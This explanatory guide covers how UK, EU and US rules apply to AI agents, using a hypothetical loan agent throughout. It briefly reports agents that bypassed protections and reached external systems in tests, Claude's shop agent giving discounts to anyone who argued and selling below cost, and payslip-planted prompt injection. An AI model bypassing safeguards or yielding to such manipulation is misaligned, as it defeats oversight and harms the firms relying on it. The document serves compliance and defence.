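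Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted the requests for evidence and picked out the most specific in each theme:

| Theme | Requests | Most specific request |
|---|---|---|
| Data security | 5 | Logs that record an agent's identity with its actions and reveal tampering |
| Transparency | 8 | Summaries and audit trails of what an agent did, and with whose data |
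| Accountability | 5 | What developers should tell deployers about who is a controller and who is a processor |
| Automated decision-making | 5 | How logging supports lawful decisions in several stages |
| Fairness and purpose limitation | 3 | Real examples of how firms judged whether a new purpose was compatible |
| Lawful processing | 4 | How firms weigh their legitimate interests when training models that direct other agents |

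A further seven questions ask about adoption, including whether uncertainty over data protection has delayed or stopped any projects.

The request about decisions in several stages concerns the same problem as the loan agent's closed applications. The ICO evidently doesn't think firms have a standard answer yet. It expects them to build data protection into agents by design and by default, but acknowledges that policy alone can't solve many of the difficulties.

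The ICO is firmer on responsibility. Its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report on online advertising, finds that agents create no new set of data protection requirements in that field, and that a firm can't transfer its responsibility by having an agent do the work. It also tells firms to get evidence from suppliers about data sources, purposes and controls, rather than rely on labels or contractual assurances alone. Although the report is about advertising, the lender would be wise to ask for the same evidence from anyone who sells it a loan agent.

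The ICO has also started asking OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about particular incidents in recent tests and deployments, Stan (2026) reported on 8 October in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. Some of the reported cases involved agents that bypassed protections or accessed external systems such as Hugging Face. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

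The ICO will use the answers to the call for evidence to inform its guidance and its forthcoming statutory code on AI and automated decisions, both of which will matter more to firms than the call itself. The ICO's plans page, *Next steps*, lists public consultations in 2026 on updating its guidance on automated decisions in light of the 2025 Act. The ICO (2026) has also promised separate guidance on agents.

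## What does the EU AI Act require of an agent?

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on the Act's help site, the existing definitions cover them. The Act defines an AI system as one that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as recommendations or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. An agent that reads a loan application and orders a payment fits this definition.

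The model inside an agent is usually a general-purpose AI model, which the Act defines separately as a model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under the Act, the company that trained the loan agent's model has duties for that model, while the agent's provider and the lender have duties for the system built on it.

The Commission describes its thinking about agents as preliminary. For now, a firm mainly needs to know whether its agent is a high-risk system, because most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems.

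### How an agent becomes high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an independent safety assessment under EU law. A second route matters more for agents that work with data and APIs. A system is normally high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the specific uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. Evaluating people's creditworthiness is a listed use, so the loan agent qualifies.

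The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) excludes loans for leisure or travel from the high-risk category, but a system meant for both those and ordinary loans is still high-risk. The draft also excludes AI whose main purpose is to detect fraud. A separate program that looks for forged payslips would therefore fall outside the category, even if the lender used its results when assessing creditworthiness. The credit bureau's scoring system, if it uses AI, is high-risk in its own right, even though the lender makes the final decision.

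The provider's intended purpose helps determine whether an agent is high-risk, and the European Commission would infer that purpose from everything the provider publishes, including sales material. If a software company advertised an office agent as suitable for any task and its examples showed the agent assessing borrowers, terms of service that forbid credit assessment would not keep the agent out of the high-risk category. A customer can also change the purpose. If a lender buys an agent meant only for drafting letters and uses it to judge creditworthiness, the lender takes on the provider's duties.

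A high-risk lending agent remains high-risk under the AI Act even if it only makes recommendations to a human reviewer. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, no longer applies once a loan officer has a genuine influence on each decision.

The consultation on the draft guidelines closed on 23 July 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version yet. The final guidelines won't be binding either, since only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

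### The exemptions, and why profiling removes them

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system with an Annex III use if the system does one of four limited things:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories;
- it improves the result of work a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review;
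- it prepares for an assessment, for example by translating an application.

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly. A program that returns incomplete forms to applicants could qualify, as could one that summarises medical reports for an official who then reviews the reports. A program that labels documents as more or less useful could not qualify, nor could one that recommends a particular outcome, because a recommendation plays a decisive part in the decision.

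The provider judges for itself whether an exemption applies. It has to document this assessment and register the system in a public EU database. An authority that disagrees can order changes, and can impose a penalty if it finds that the provider misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk duties. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software vendor, still listed both the assessment and the database entry as requirements for using an exemption in late July, after the EU had amended the Act.

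A system that profiles people does not qualify for any exemption, and predicting whether an applicant will repay a loan is profiling. The exemptions are therefore of little use to the lender. The final guidelines are unlikely to change that, because the rule on profiling is in the Act itself.

### Agents made of several parts

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider could not avoid the high-risk category just by dividing the loan agent into smaller systems, such as one that extracts figures from payslips, one that compares income with spending, and one that drafts a recommendation. If the parts together materially influence a decision about someone, the Commission treats them as one system, and a part that would have been exempt alone loses its exemption. The draft expressly applies this rule to agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A part can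 stay exempt only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence how anyone handles an individual case.

It remains hard to classify a design in which the model only extracts the applicant's income and a fixed rule accepts or refuses the loan. The fixed rule probably isn't an AI system, and the Act lists turning documents into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. But the extracted figure determines the outcome, and nobody checks it. The draft's separability test suggests that this design is high-risk, although the passage concerns combinations of several AI systems and this design has only one. The lender would be safer treating it as high-risk until the Commission or a court settles the point.

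### When the duties start

The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the official record lists as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It is a separate law from the data protection amendments that the Council and Parliament have still to negotiate. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

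| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those on transparency |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans; marking of generated content by certain systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as creditworthiness |
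| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider meets the requirement the standard covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The lender has a year left to prepare but can't yet read most of the standards it would want to follow.

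The European Commission explains in the draft that the high-risk rules apply to older systems in private use only if their design changes significantly after 2 August 2026. The draft predates the final text of the Omnibus, so a lender hoping to rely on this rule should check the amended Act.

### What the provider must do

If the lender builds the loan agent for its own use, it has both the provider's duties in this part and the deployer's duties below.

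The provider's work starts with risk management under Article 9, which requires it to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, test the result and repeat the process for as long as the system is in use. This covers risks from foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. For the loan agent, the risks would include indirect discrimination, for example through spending patterns that reveal someone's religion, and refusals based on misread payslips.

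Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically over its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the aim is a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. The Act prescribes no log format for most systems, so providers have to work out what makes a log adequate. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

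Under Article 13, the provider must give deployers instructions that let them interpret the system's output and use it properly. These cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that create risks, the oversight measures and how to collect the logs. A lender that buys a loan agent should expect to learn from them whether the agent performs worse for some groups, such as self-employed people with irregular incomes.

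The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out what the people responsible for human oversight of a high-risk system must be able to do. They must understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output and remain aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to override its output in any particular case and halt the system in a safe state. The provider must build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place.

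Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It does not name prompt injection, but it covers outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its output, for example by planting commands in a payslip. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats minimising an agent's privileges through controls outside the model as one of the main security challenges under the Act. An instruction telling the loan agent to ignore such commands would therefore be weak evidence of compliance.

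Before launch, the provider checks the system against all these requirements in a conformity assessment. For a creditworthiness system, the provider does this without an outside body. It then signs a declaration, applies the CE marking and registers the system, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* sets out.

The provider still has two duties after launch. Article 72 requires it to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. Article 73 requires it to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them and sooner in the most serious cases. A serious incident can be a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the loan agent systematically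 refused applicants of one ethnic background, that would probably be a serious incident. A single €5,000 payment to a fraudster probably would not, although the lender may have to report it under other rules.

### What the deployer must do

Most of the deployer's duties are in Article 26. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the lender must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people and monitor how the system works. It must also manage the input data it controls and tell people when it uses the system in decisions about them. The duty to follow instructions matters more for an agent than for most software, because connecting a new tool can take the agent outside the use the provider tested.

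The deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Banks and similar institutions keep them as part of the records that financial services law already requires, according to the text of the article on the software vendor Cyberday's site. They can also meet the monitoring duty by following that law's internal governance rules, under a provision that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. A consumer lender should check that EU financial services law subjects it to such rules before relying on either provision.

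If the lender identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities, according to the article's text as quoted by the compliance site Blue Note Logic. OpenAI's delay in telling Services Australia about the Medicare breach would have been hard to reconcile with this deadline if that agent had been a high-risk system in the EU.

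The lender also has to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 before first using the agent. Among private firms, this duty applies only to those that provide public services or use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment describes how and how often the firm will use the system, who it may affect, what harm it could cause them, who will oversee it, and what the firm will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The lender can build on its data protection impact assessment where the two overlap, but it also has to consider harm that has little to do with data protection, such as the effect of a wrong refusal on someone who needs the money for rent.

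### Can people follow an agent and stop it?

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems designed to work largely independently of people. The paper attributes this to a wider problem, the Act's tacit assumption that a system has clear bounds when a firm deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each party's role is clear.

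One of their examples is an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop. Claude found products that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who argued for them. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. The shop's losses came from many small actions, and an overseer who looked at any one discount might have seen nothing wrong.

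Article 14 gives this criticism some support because it describes people who monitor a system, interpret its output and intervene. Doing that for every tool call soon becomes impossible. If the loan agent handled 400 applications a day and made six calls for each, an officer spending 20 seconds per call would need more than 13 hours a day to review them.

But Article 14 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context, not a review of every call. Only two of the loan agent's five tools change anything, so an officer could review proposed refusals and unusual payments while software checked the other calls. The criticism is stronger for agents without such obvious points for human review.

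To halt an agent in a safe state, the system needs a stop button and a way to identify unfinished tasks and pass them to a person. Otherwise, if the lender stops the loan agent after it has recorded an acceptance but before it has ordered the payment, the applicant may have a binding contract but no money.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to oversee agents whose individual actions nobody can follow. Its example is a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. Approving every reply would defeat the purpose of having the agent, while reviewing patterns once a month would catch a breach of confidence too late. The paper proposes that the leader set an agenda in advance, with rules, constraints, values, and conditions under which the agent must hand a matter to a person. The agent works within that agenda,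 and the leader afterwards inspects the logs and the agent's justifications and revises the agenda.

The proposal draws on Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control for highly automated systems, which divides a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring gets harder as automation increases because attention drifts, so more of the supervision has to happen before and after the machine acts. For the loan agent, the lender might decide in advance that no payment goes out without a bureau result, that an unreadable payslip always goes to an officer, and that the agent stops for the day if refusals rise sharply. Officers would then study a sample of traces each week and adjust those rules.

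Baum and colleagues consider setting rules in advance arguably in line with Article 14, which allows providers to build oversight measures into a system before launch. However, the Article also requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use, override it in a particular case and halt it. Rules set in advance can't meet this requirement alone, and Baum and colleagues present them as a complement to live intervention.

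Setting rules in advance also fails if the rules are wrong or the agent doesn't follow them. Baum and colleagues would call the gap in Claude's instructions that allowed the false police tip a failure of specification. They also warn that the rules can be translated badly for the agent, that the agent may not comply with them, and that the later inspection can fail. Software can enforce a rule about payments without relying on the model to comply, but it can't do that for an instruction to treat applicants considerately. So their reply works well when the lender can write an agent's important limits as checks, and less well when the agent's safety depends on the model's judgement.

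### When an agent's behaviour changes in use

Nannini and colleagues make the more drastic claim that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. Drift here means that an agent's behavior changes during use without anyone deliberately redesigning it. This can happen when the agent stores memories of earlier tasks, when it adjusts to feedback, or when a supplier updates the model behind an API.

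Suppose the loan agent keeps notes on past applications. After six months, it starts refusing people with irregular incomes, although nobody at the lender has changed its code or instructions, perhaps because its notes include several such people who fell behind on repayments.

The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change after launch that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose. A provider that can't tell when or how its agent changed can't tell whether it needs a new assessment, or whether the accuracy figures in its instructions still hold.

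The argument is sound, but it covers only drift that the provider cannot trace. Under the Act, a system that keeps learning may change in ways the provider planned for and documented in the original assessment. The lender can make drift much less likely by keeping the model version fixed and clearing the agent's memory after each application. It can check for drift by running the same test applications every month. If the agent accepted 124 of 200 at launch and now accepts only 94 of the same 200, ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the drop.

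Nobody has settled how much change is too much. A fall from 124 to 118 could be chance, or it could mean that the agent now treats a small group of applicants unfairly. The harmonised standards might eventually help, but most of them don't exist yet. Nannini and colleagues worked from drafts dated January 2026 and could describe only the quality management standard in detail. Their claim is also about the present, whereas the high-risk duties for lenders begin in December 2027. The claim is most convincing for an agent that carries memories from one customer to the next and runs on a model its supplier can change without notice.

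### Agents that are not high-risk

Many business agents are not used for any purpose listed in Annex III. An agent that answers questions about deliveries, writes code or pays invoices is usually not high-risk, and the Act requires far less of it than of a high-risk agent.

The Act's bans apply to every AI system. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, and the Commission considers two particularly relevant to agents: harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. A sales agent that learned to push expensive credit on people in financial distress could violate the second if it caused them significant harm. The Commission notes that developers may need to design safeguards against such behaviour, even if nobody intends it.

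Article 50 on transparency has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated content in a form that software can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some published texts on matters of public interest. The Commission has issued guidelines, and a voluntary code of practice covers marking, as the law firm COBALT notes. Article 50 also applies to high-risk systems, so if the loan agent chats with applicants, its provider must already make sure they know it is an AI system.

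The Act places extra obligations on the developer of an agent's underlying model if it is a general-purpose model with systemic risk, meaning its capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. A model's autonomy and ability to use tools can determine whether the Commission places it in that group. The developer must then consider the model's use in agents when managing those risks. This may make the model safer, but it doesn't limit what a firm connects the model to.

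If an agent isn't high-risk, the AI Act does not require the firm itself to keep logs, arrange human oversight or secure the agent. This is because the Act classifies agents by their purpose rather than by what they can do. Annex III covers an agent that recommends whether to lend someone €300 for a fridge, but not one that pays a manufacturer's suppliers millions of euros a month. The research task that led OpenAI's agent into the Medicare portal would not have been an Annex III use either. Nannini and colleagues therefore advise providers to begin with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The invoice agent's inventory would include its access to the company's bank account, which does not affect its classification under the Act.

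## What do security, finance and health rules ask of a firm that uses agents?

The AI Act requires little of an agent that pays invoices, but older rules on security, health data, card payments and finance may still apply to it. The people who wrote them mostly had employees and ordinary software in mind. The rules cover agents anyway, because they protect certain data and systems regardless of who or what is using them. Four of them come up most often:

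| Regime | Who has to meet it | Who checks | How long to keep logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, a US type of audit report on service companies | Nobody by law, but business customers often demand a report | An independent accounting firm | No set period |
| HIPAA, the US health privacy law | Healthcare providers, health insurers, claims clearing houses, and contractors that handle patient data for them | The Department of Health and Human Services | No set period for logs; six years for required documentation |
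| PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard | Businesses that store, process or transmit card data, or can affect its security | Card companies and banks, often through an outside assessor | 12 months, with the latest three immediately available |
| DORA, the EU regulation on digital resilience in finance | Banks, insurers, payment firms and other listed financial firms | Financial supervisors | The firm sets a period based on risk |

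DORA applies to the lender in the example if it is a bank or a licensed payment firm. DORA doesn't cover a company that only makes loans, although national law can extend the rules to it. PCI DSS applies if the lender takes repayments by card. HIPAA doesn't apply, even though account histories show payments to clinics, because the lender neither provides healthcare nor handles patient data for anyone who does. If the lender buys its agent from a software company, it will probably ask that company for a SOC 2 report.

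### What a SOC 2 report covers

In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm examines a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In practice every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add the others.

Three groups of security criteria matter most for agents:

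- *Access (CC6).* The company authorises users before it issues credentials, removes credentials that users no longer need, and takes account of least privilege and segregation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task between people.
- *Operations (CC7).* The company monitors its systems for anomalies, decides whether they are security incidents and responds to those that are.
- *Change (CC8).* The company authorises, documents, tests and approves changes to its software, data, infrastructure and procedures.

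Agents make the criterion on change harder to meet. A developer can alter what an agent does by editing one sentence of its instructions or connecting one more tool, but many companies' approval procedures cover only code. If the loan agent's supplier rewrote the agent's instruction about unreadable payslips, an auditor should expect to see an approval and a test result for that edit, as for a code change. To check access, the auditor would ask for a list of the agent's credentials, the name of each one's approver and the date of the last review. To check operations, the auditor could usefully ask for one real alert about the agent and a record of how staff responded.

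### Why a SOC 2 report is not a licence

A SOC 2 report gives an auditor's opinion on a firm's controls. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. An auditor who finds a significant problem can issue a qualified opinion. No public authority grants permission to operate based on the report.

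The company being audited has a lot of influence over what the auditor looks at. The criteria describe outcomes, and the company selects the controls that are meant to achieve them. It also writes the description of the system under audit. A supplier could therefore get a clean report on its customer portal while leaving the loan agent out of the description. Even if the agent is included, a report on security alone would not cover whether it calculates applicants' income correctly. A report on processing integrity could cover that, but not whether the refusals are fair.

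Auditors also work from samples. Suppose the supplier made 300 changes in a year, nine of them without approval. An auditor who checks 25 at random has about a 45% chance of missing all nine.

The lender should read the exceptions the auditor found as well as the opinion. It should also look for controls that customers are expected to run themselves, such as removing former employees' access, and for any suppliers the report leaves out. The company that runs the underlying model may well be one of those suppliers.

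### Patient data

Suppose a US hospital uses an agent to prepare insurance claims from patient records. HIPAA's Security Rule covers the electronic records and also binds the hospital's "business associates", the outside firms that handle patient data on its behalf. If the hospital sends records to a company that runs the model, that company becomes a business associate, so the hospital needs a contract with it that includes specific safeguards.

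The Security Rule requires the hospital to allow access only to "persons or software programs" that have been granted access rights, so the agent needs a documented grant, as a person does. The hospital must also assign each user a unique name or number for identification and tracking. The audit controls provision requires mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing patient data, and another provision requires regular reviews of those records. The rule does not specify what each log entry must contain.

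Under the minimum-necessary rule, which is in HIPAA's separate Privacy Rule, the hospital must make reasonable efforts to limit the information it uses, discloses or requests to what the purpose requires. A healthcare provider's requests for treatment are exempt, but billing is not. The hospital would struggle to defend a tool that returns a patient's whole chart, including treatment for depression, when the agent is preparing a claim for an ankle X-ray. A tool that returned only the record of the visit being billed would solve most of the problem.

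Hospitals usually apply this rule to staff by job, so a billing clerk sees billing information. This works poorly for an agent because it can go through thousands of charts overnight and may combine several jobs. It makes more sense to set an agent's access for each task.

After a complaint or a breach, an investigator would probably ask for the hospital's risk analysis, the agent's access grant, the contract with the model company, the logs, and proof that somebody reviewed them. The health department proposed a stricter Security Rule in January 2025, so hospitals should check the current text before designing controls.

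### Card numbers

PCI DSS binds businesses through their contracts with banks and card companies. Version 4 of the standard is much more specific than HIPAA:

- *Requirement 7* limits access to what a person's job requires. It also covers accounts that software uses, which may have only the privileges the software needs to operate. The business must review people's access every six months, and review software accounts at intervals it sets through a risk analysis.
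- *Requirement 8* gives every user a unique ID. It allows shared accounts only as an exception, and each action must still be traceable to an individual.
- *Requirement 10* requires logs of all individual access to card data. An entry shows the user, the type of event, the date and time, whether the attempt succeeded, where it came from, and which data or system it affected. The business must review the most important logs daily, using automated tools.

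The main new problem with agents is that their traces can contain card data. Suppose the lender adds a chat agent for repayments and a customer types in a card number. The number enters the model's input, the trace and perhaps the model company's own logs, which brings all of those systems within the standard's scope. The lender has to make the stored number unreadable. If the customer also types the card's short security code, the lender may not keep the code once the payment has been authorised, even in encrypted form, so keeping a complete trace would break the rules.

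The lender can avoid this by sending the customer to a separate payment page and giving the agent only a token, which stands in for the card number and is useless to a thief. An assessor would want a diagram of everywhere card data goes, a list of the agent account's privileges, and a sample log from, say, eleven months ago. Searching the traces for anything that looks like a card number would also be a sensible test.

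### Banks, DORA and the model supplier

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025. It requires financial firms to allow only the access to systems and data that approved activities need, and to record, test and approve changes to their systems. The detailed rules add least privilege and access reviews at least once a year, or every six months for systems that support critical or important functions. They also require firms to decide which events to log and to protect the logs from tampering.

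If the lender is a bank and reaches its model through another company's API, it is buying a technology service under DORA and stays fully responsible for meeting its obligations. It must enter the contract in a register, and the contract must cover matters such as where the supplier processes data and how it will help with incidents. If the service supports a critical or important function, as lending may well be for a consumer lender, the contract must also include rights to inspect and audit the supplier. The bank can use the supplier's audit reports, such as SOC 2, as evidence, but under the detailed rules it can't rely on them alone over time.

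The bank also needs an exit plan for such a service. For data storage, this mostly means copying the data somewhere else. Replacing a language model is harder, since the new model may accept and refuse different applicants. The bank would have to rerun its test applications and examine the differences before switching, so the plan needs to do more than name a second supplier.

A bank must send its supervisor a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Failing to look for incidents could delay the 24-hour deadline, but DORA separately requires the bank to detect anomalies promptly. A supervisor could ask to see the register entry, the last test of the exit plan, and a timeline from the agent's first wrong payment to the notification.

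### When does an agent need the FCA's permission?

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, published its expectations for agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on 24 November 2026. They cover financial firms, technology companies and social media platforms. The FCA is concerned that agents could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity" (quoted in Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026).

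Whether a product needs authorisation depends on what it does. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, draws the line where an agent goes from giving information to acting, for example by moving money, arranging borrowing or making investment decisions. An agent can need authorisation without making any transaction, so this is a useful first test but not a complete one. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, lists the activities that may require authorisation: payment services, financial promotions, authorised information services, credit broking or intermediation, and financial advice.

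An update can also bring a product under regulation, as Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) points out. For example, if a budgeting app shows current loan rates and an update lets its agent submit loan applications for users, the company may become a credit broker. The developer should therefore check whether the product needs authorisation each time it adds a tool. Calling itself a technology provider won't help, because Parliament decides which activities are regulated and the FCA can act against unauthorised services.

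The boundary may become clearer. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the FCA was to review the boundary within three to six months of the Mills Review, which examined AI in retail financial services. The law firm expected the Consumer Duty and the rules on senior managers' responsibility to stay as they are.

### What stays with a UK firm

A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether they build an agent or buy one. Albu reports that the FCA expects firms to show they understand how autonomous a system is, what risks it creates, and which controls can manage those risks in real time and under stress. Under the Consumer Duty, firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. If a UK version of the lender were giving customers loans they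 couldn't repay, its supplier's test results would not be enough to show that it had met that duty.

The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who send their own agents. A firm needs to work out how it will recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and where the customer can get help. It should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders, and what liabilities it would then take on.

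FCA guidance tells consumers that they can approve each transaction or let an agent act within set limits, according to Business Quarter. A lender can't see those limits unless the agent passes them on in a form the lender can check. If a customer authorises an agent to borrow up to £1,000, the agent could apply for £3,000 without the lender knowing that it had exceeded its limit.

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October and updated on 1 December, gives firms examples of good and poor practice. The examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. They draw on the FCA's supervision, its contact with industry and its programmes for testing AI. According to a Latham & Watkins analysis in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), firms had found it hard to apply existing rules to AI, and a parliamentary committee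 had called for practical guidance by the end of the year. On 30 November, O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA says agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to prove they meet the FCA's expectations. *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK*, by another law firm, Kennedys, says that proof might cover who owns the process, who approved it before launch, how the firm controls changes, and how it monitors bias, drift, errors and outages. The firm should also record how it considered customers' outcomes when it designed the system. For a loan agent, that record could include test results for applicants with irregular incomes, dated before launch.

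### US brokers and banks

US financial regulators have said less about agents, and most of it is optional. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, says in *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, that its existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. Rule 3110 is the most relevant because it requires firms to have a supervisory system reasonably designed and tailored to their business.

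For agents, FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor access and data handling, where to involve a person, how to track actions and decisions, and how to restrict what an agent does. For generative AI in general, its suggestions include logging prompts and outputs and recording which model version the firm used and when. These suggestions do not add to the rules, and *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by FINRA executive Ruppert, states that its observations create no new requirements. But the post also acknowledges that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. A firm that simply copies its procedures for supervising human brokers may therefore find it hard to call the result "reasonably designed".

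*FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI*, by the law firm Snell & Wilmer, goes further than FINRA. It recommends logging intermediate tool calls and data fetches, because a log of outputs is not enough to reconstruct what happened. No rule explicitly requires this, but a firm that keeps full traces will already have these records.

Banks have long followed federal guidance on model risk, the danger of losing money or breaking the law because a quantitative model is wrong or misused. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), replaced the main guidance, which dated from 2011. The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". It is not enforceable, and the agencies expect it to matter most to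 banks with over $30 billion in assets.

A bank should still control its agents despite the exclusion. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's blog post, quotes the guidance as saying that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls on excluded tools. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that supervisors can still criticise a bank whose poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

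In a US version of the loan agent, the guidance would cover the statistical credit score but not the language model that extracts income from a payslip, nor simple fixed rules with no statistical or financial theory behind them. If the language model reads €1,200 as €12,000 and passes that figure to the score, a bank that has validated only the score will miss the error.

### Whose name goes in the log?

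Several of these regimes are written as though a person is behind each action. PCI DSS requires logs of individual users' access, and DORA's detailed rules require that each member of staff have a unique account and that users be identifiable at all times. HIPAA mentions software programs in its access provisions, but its rule on unique identification refers to a "user".

Firms already give each conventional program its own service account and put a named employee in charge of it. This works reasonably well for a program that copies the same files every night, but a log entry that reads "loan agent" doesn't identify the task, who started it or why the agent needed the data.

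Some firms will be tempted to run the agent under an employee's account. The log would then show a loan officer opening 400 account histories in a day, most of which the officer never saw. If one of those reads was improper, the log would not show whether the officer or the agent made it, so the officer could be wrongly blamed or could wrongly blame the agent.

The opposite mistake is to log only the agent and not the person who made the request. Suppose an employee who has no access to card numbers asks an agent to look one up, and the agent uses its own, broader account. The employee gets the number, but the log names only the agent. To satisfy PCI DSS, the firm should record the employee as well. It should also stop the agent from fetching data for an employee who isn't allowed to see it.

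A more useful entry identifies the agent, its version, the task, who or what started it, and anyone who approved the action. For many loans, the applicant's form starts the task and no employee takes part, so the lender should leave the approver field empty rather than enter a manager's name. The manager can still be responsible for the agent's permissions without being recorded as approving the action.

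SOC 2 and DORA's detailed rules also address segregation of duties, a related problem that naming people correctly does not solve. Lenders often have one employee approve a loan and another release the money, so that one person's mistake or fraud is not enough to pay out a loan. The loan agent performs both steps. Splitting it into two agents would add little protection if both used the same model and read the same forged payslip. A policy check on the bureau's result would be a better substitute for the second employee, because it doesn't depend on the payslip.

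## Who is responsible for what an agent does?

Suppose the loan agent approves a loan for someone who can't afford it. The night before, an update from the supplier of the agent's payslip-reading tool changed the income field from a monthly figure to an annual one. The tool returned 26,400, the agent treated this as monthly income, and the lender paid out €5,000 to someone who earns €2,200 a month.

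Four firms contributed. The tool supplier changed the field without warning anyone. The software company that built the agent had included no check for implausible incomes. The model developer's model didn't flag the figure. The lender let the update go live without rerunning its test applications. The borrower needs to know which firm owes a remedy, and the firms need to know which of them bears the cost, since the two may differ.

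The DRCF calls the difficulty of assigning responsibility among several parties the "many hands problem". It expects model developers to help with monitoring and emergency controls, agent builders to adapt those to the setting, and deployers to oversee the agent while it runs. The law firm Wiggin quotes the DRCF's warning that cascading errors and opaque interactions between agents "may make it harder to establish responsibility".

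### The deploying firm answers to its customers

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has the clearest rule. Under its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for its agent's actions just as it is for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law may have to compensate customers and pay a fine. *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a note by the law firm RPC, puts the maximum fine at £300,000 or 10% of global turnover, whichever is higher, and adds that the CMA can enforce the law directly.

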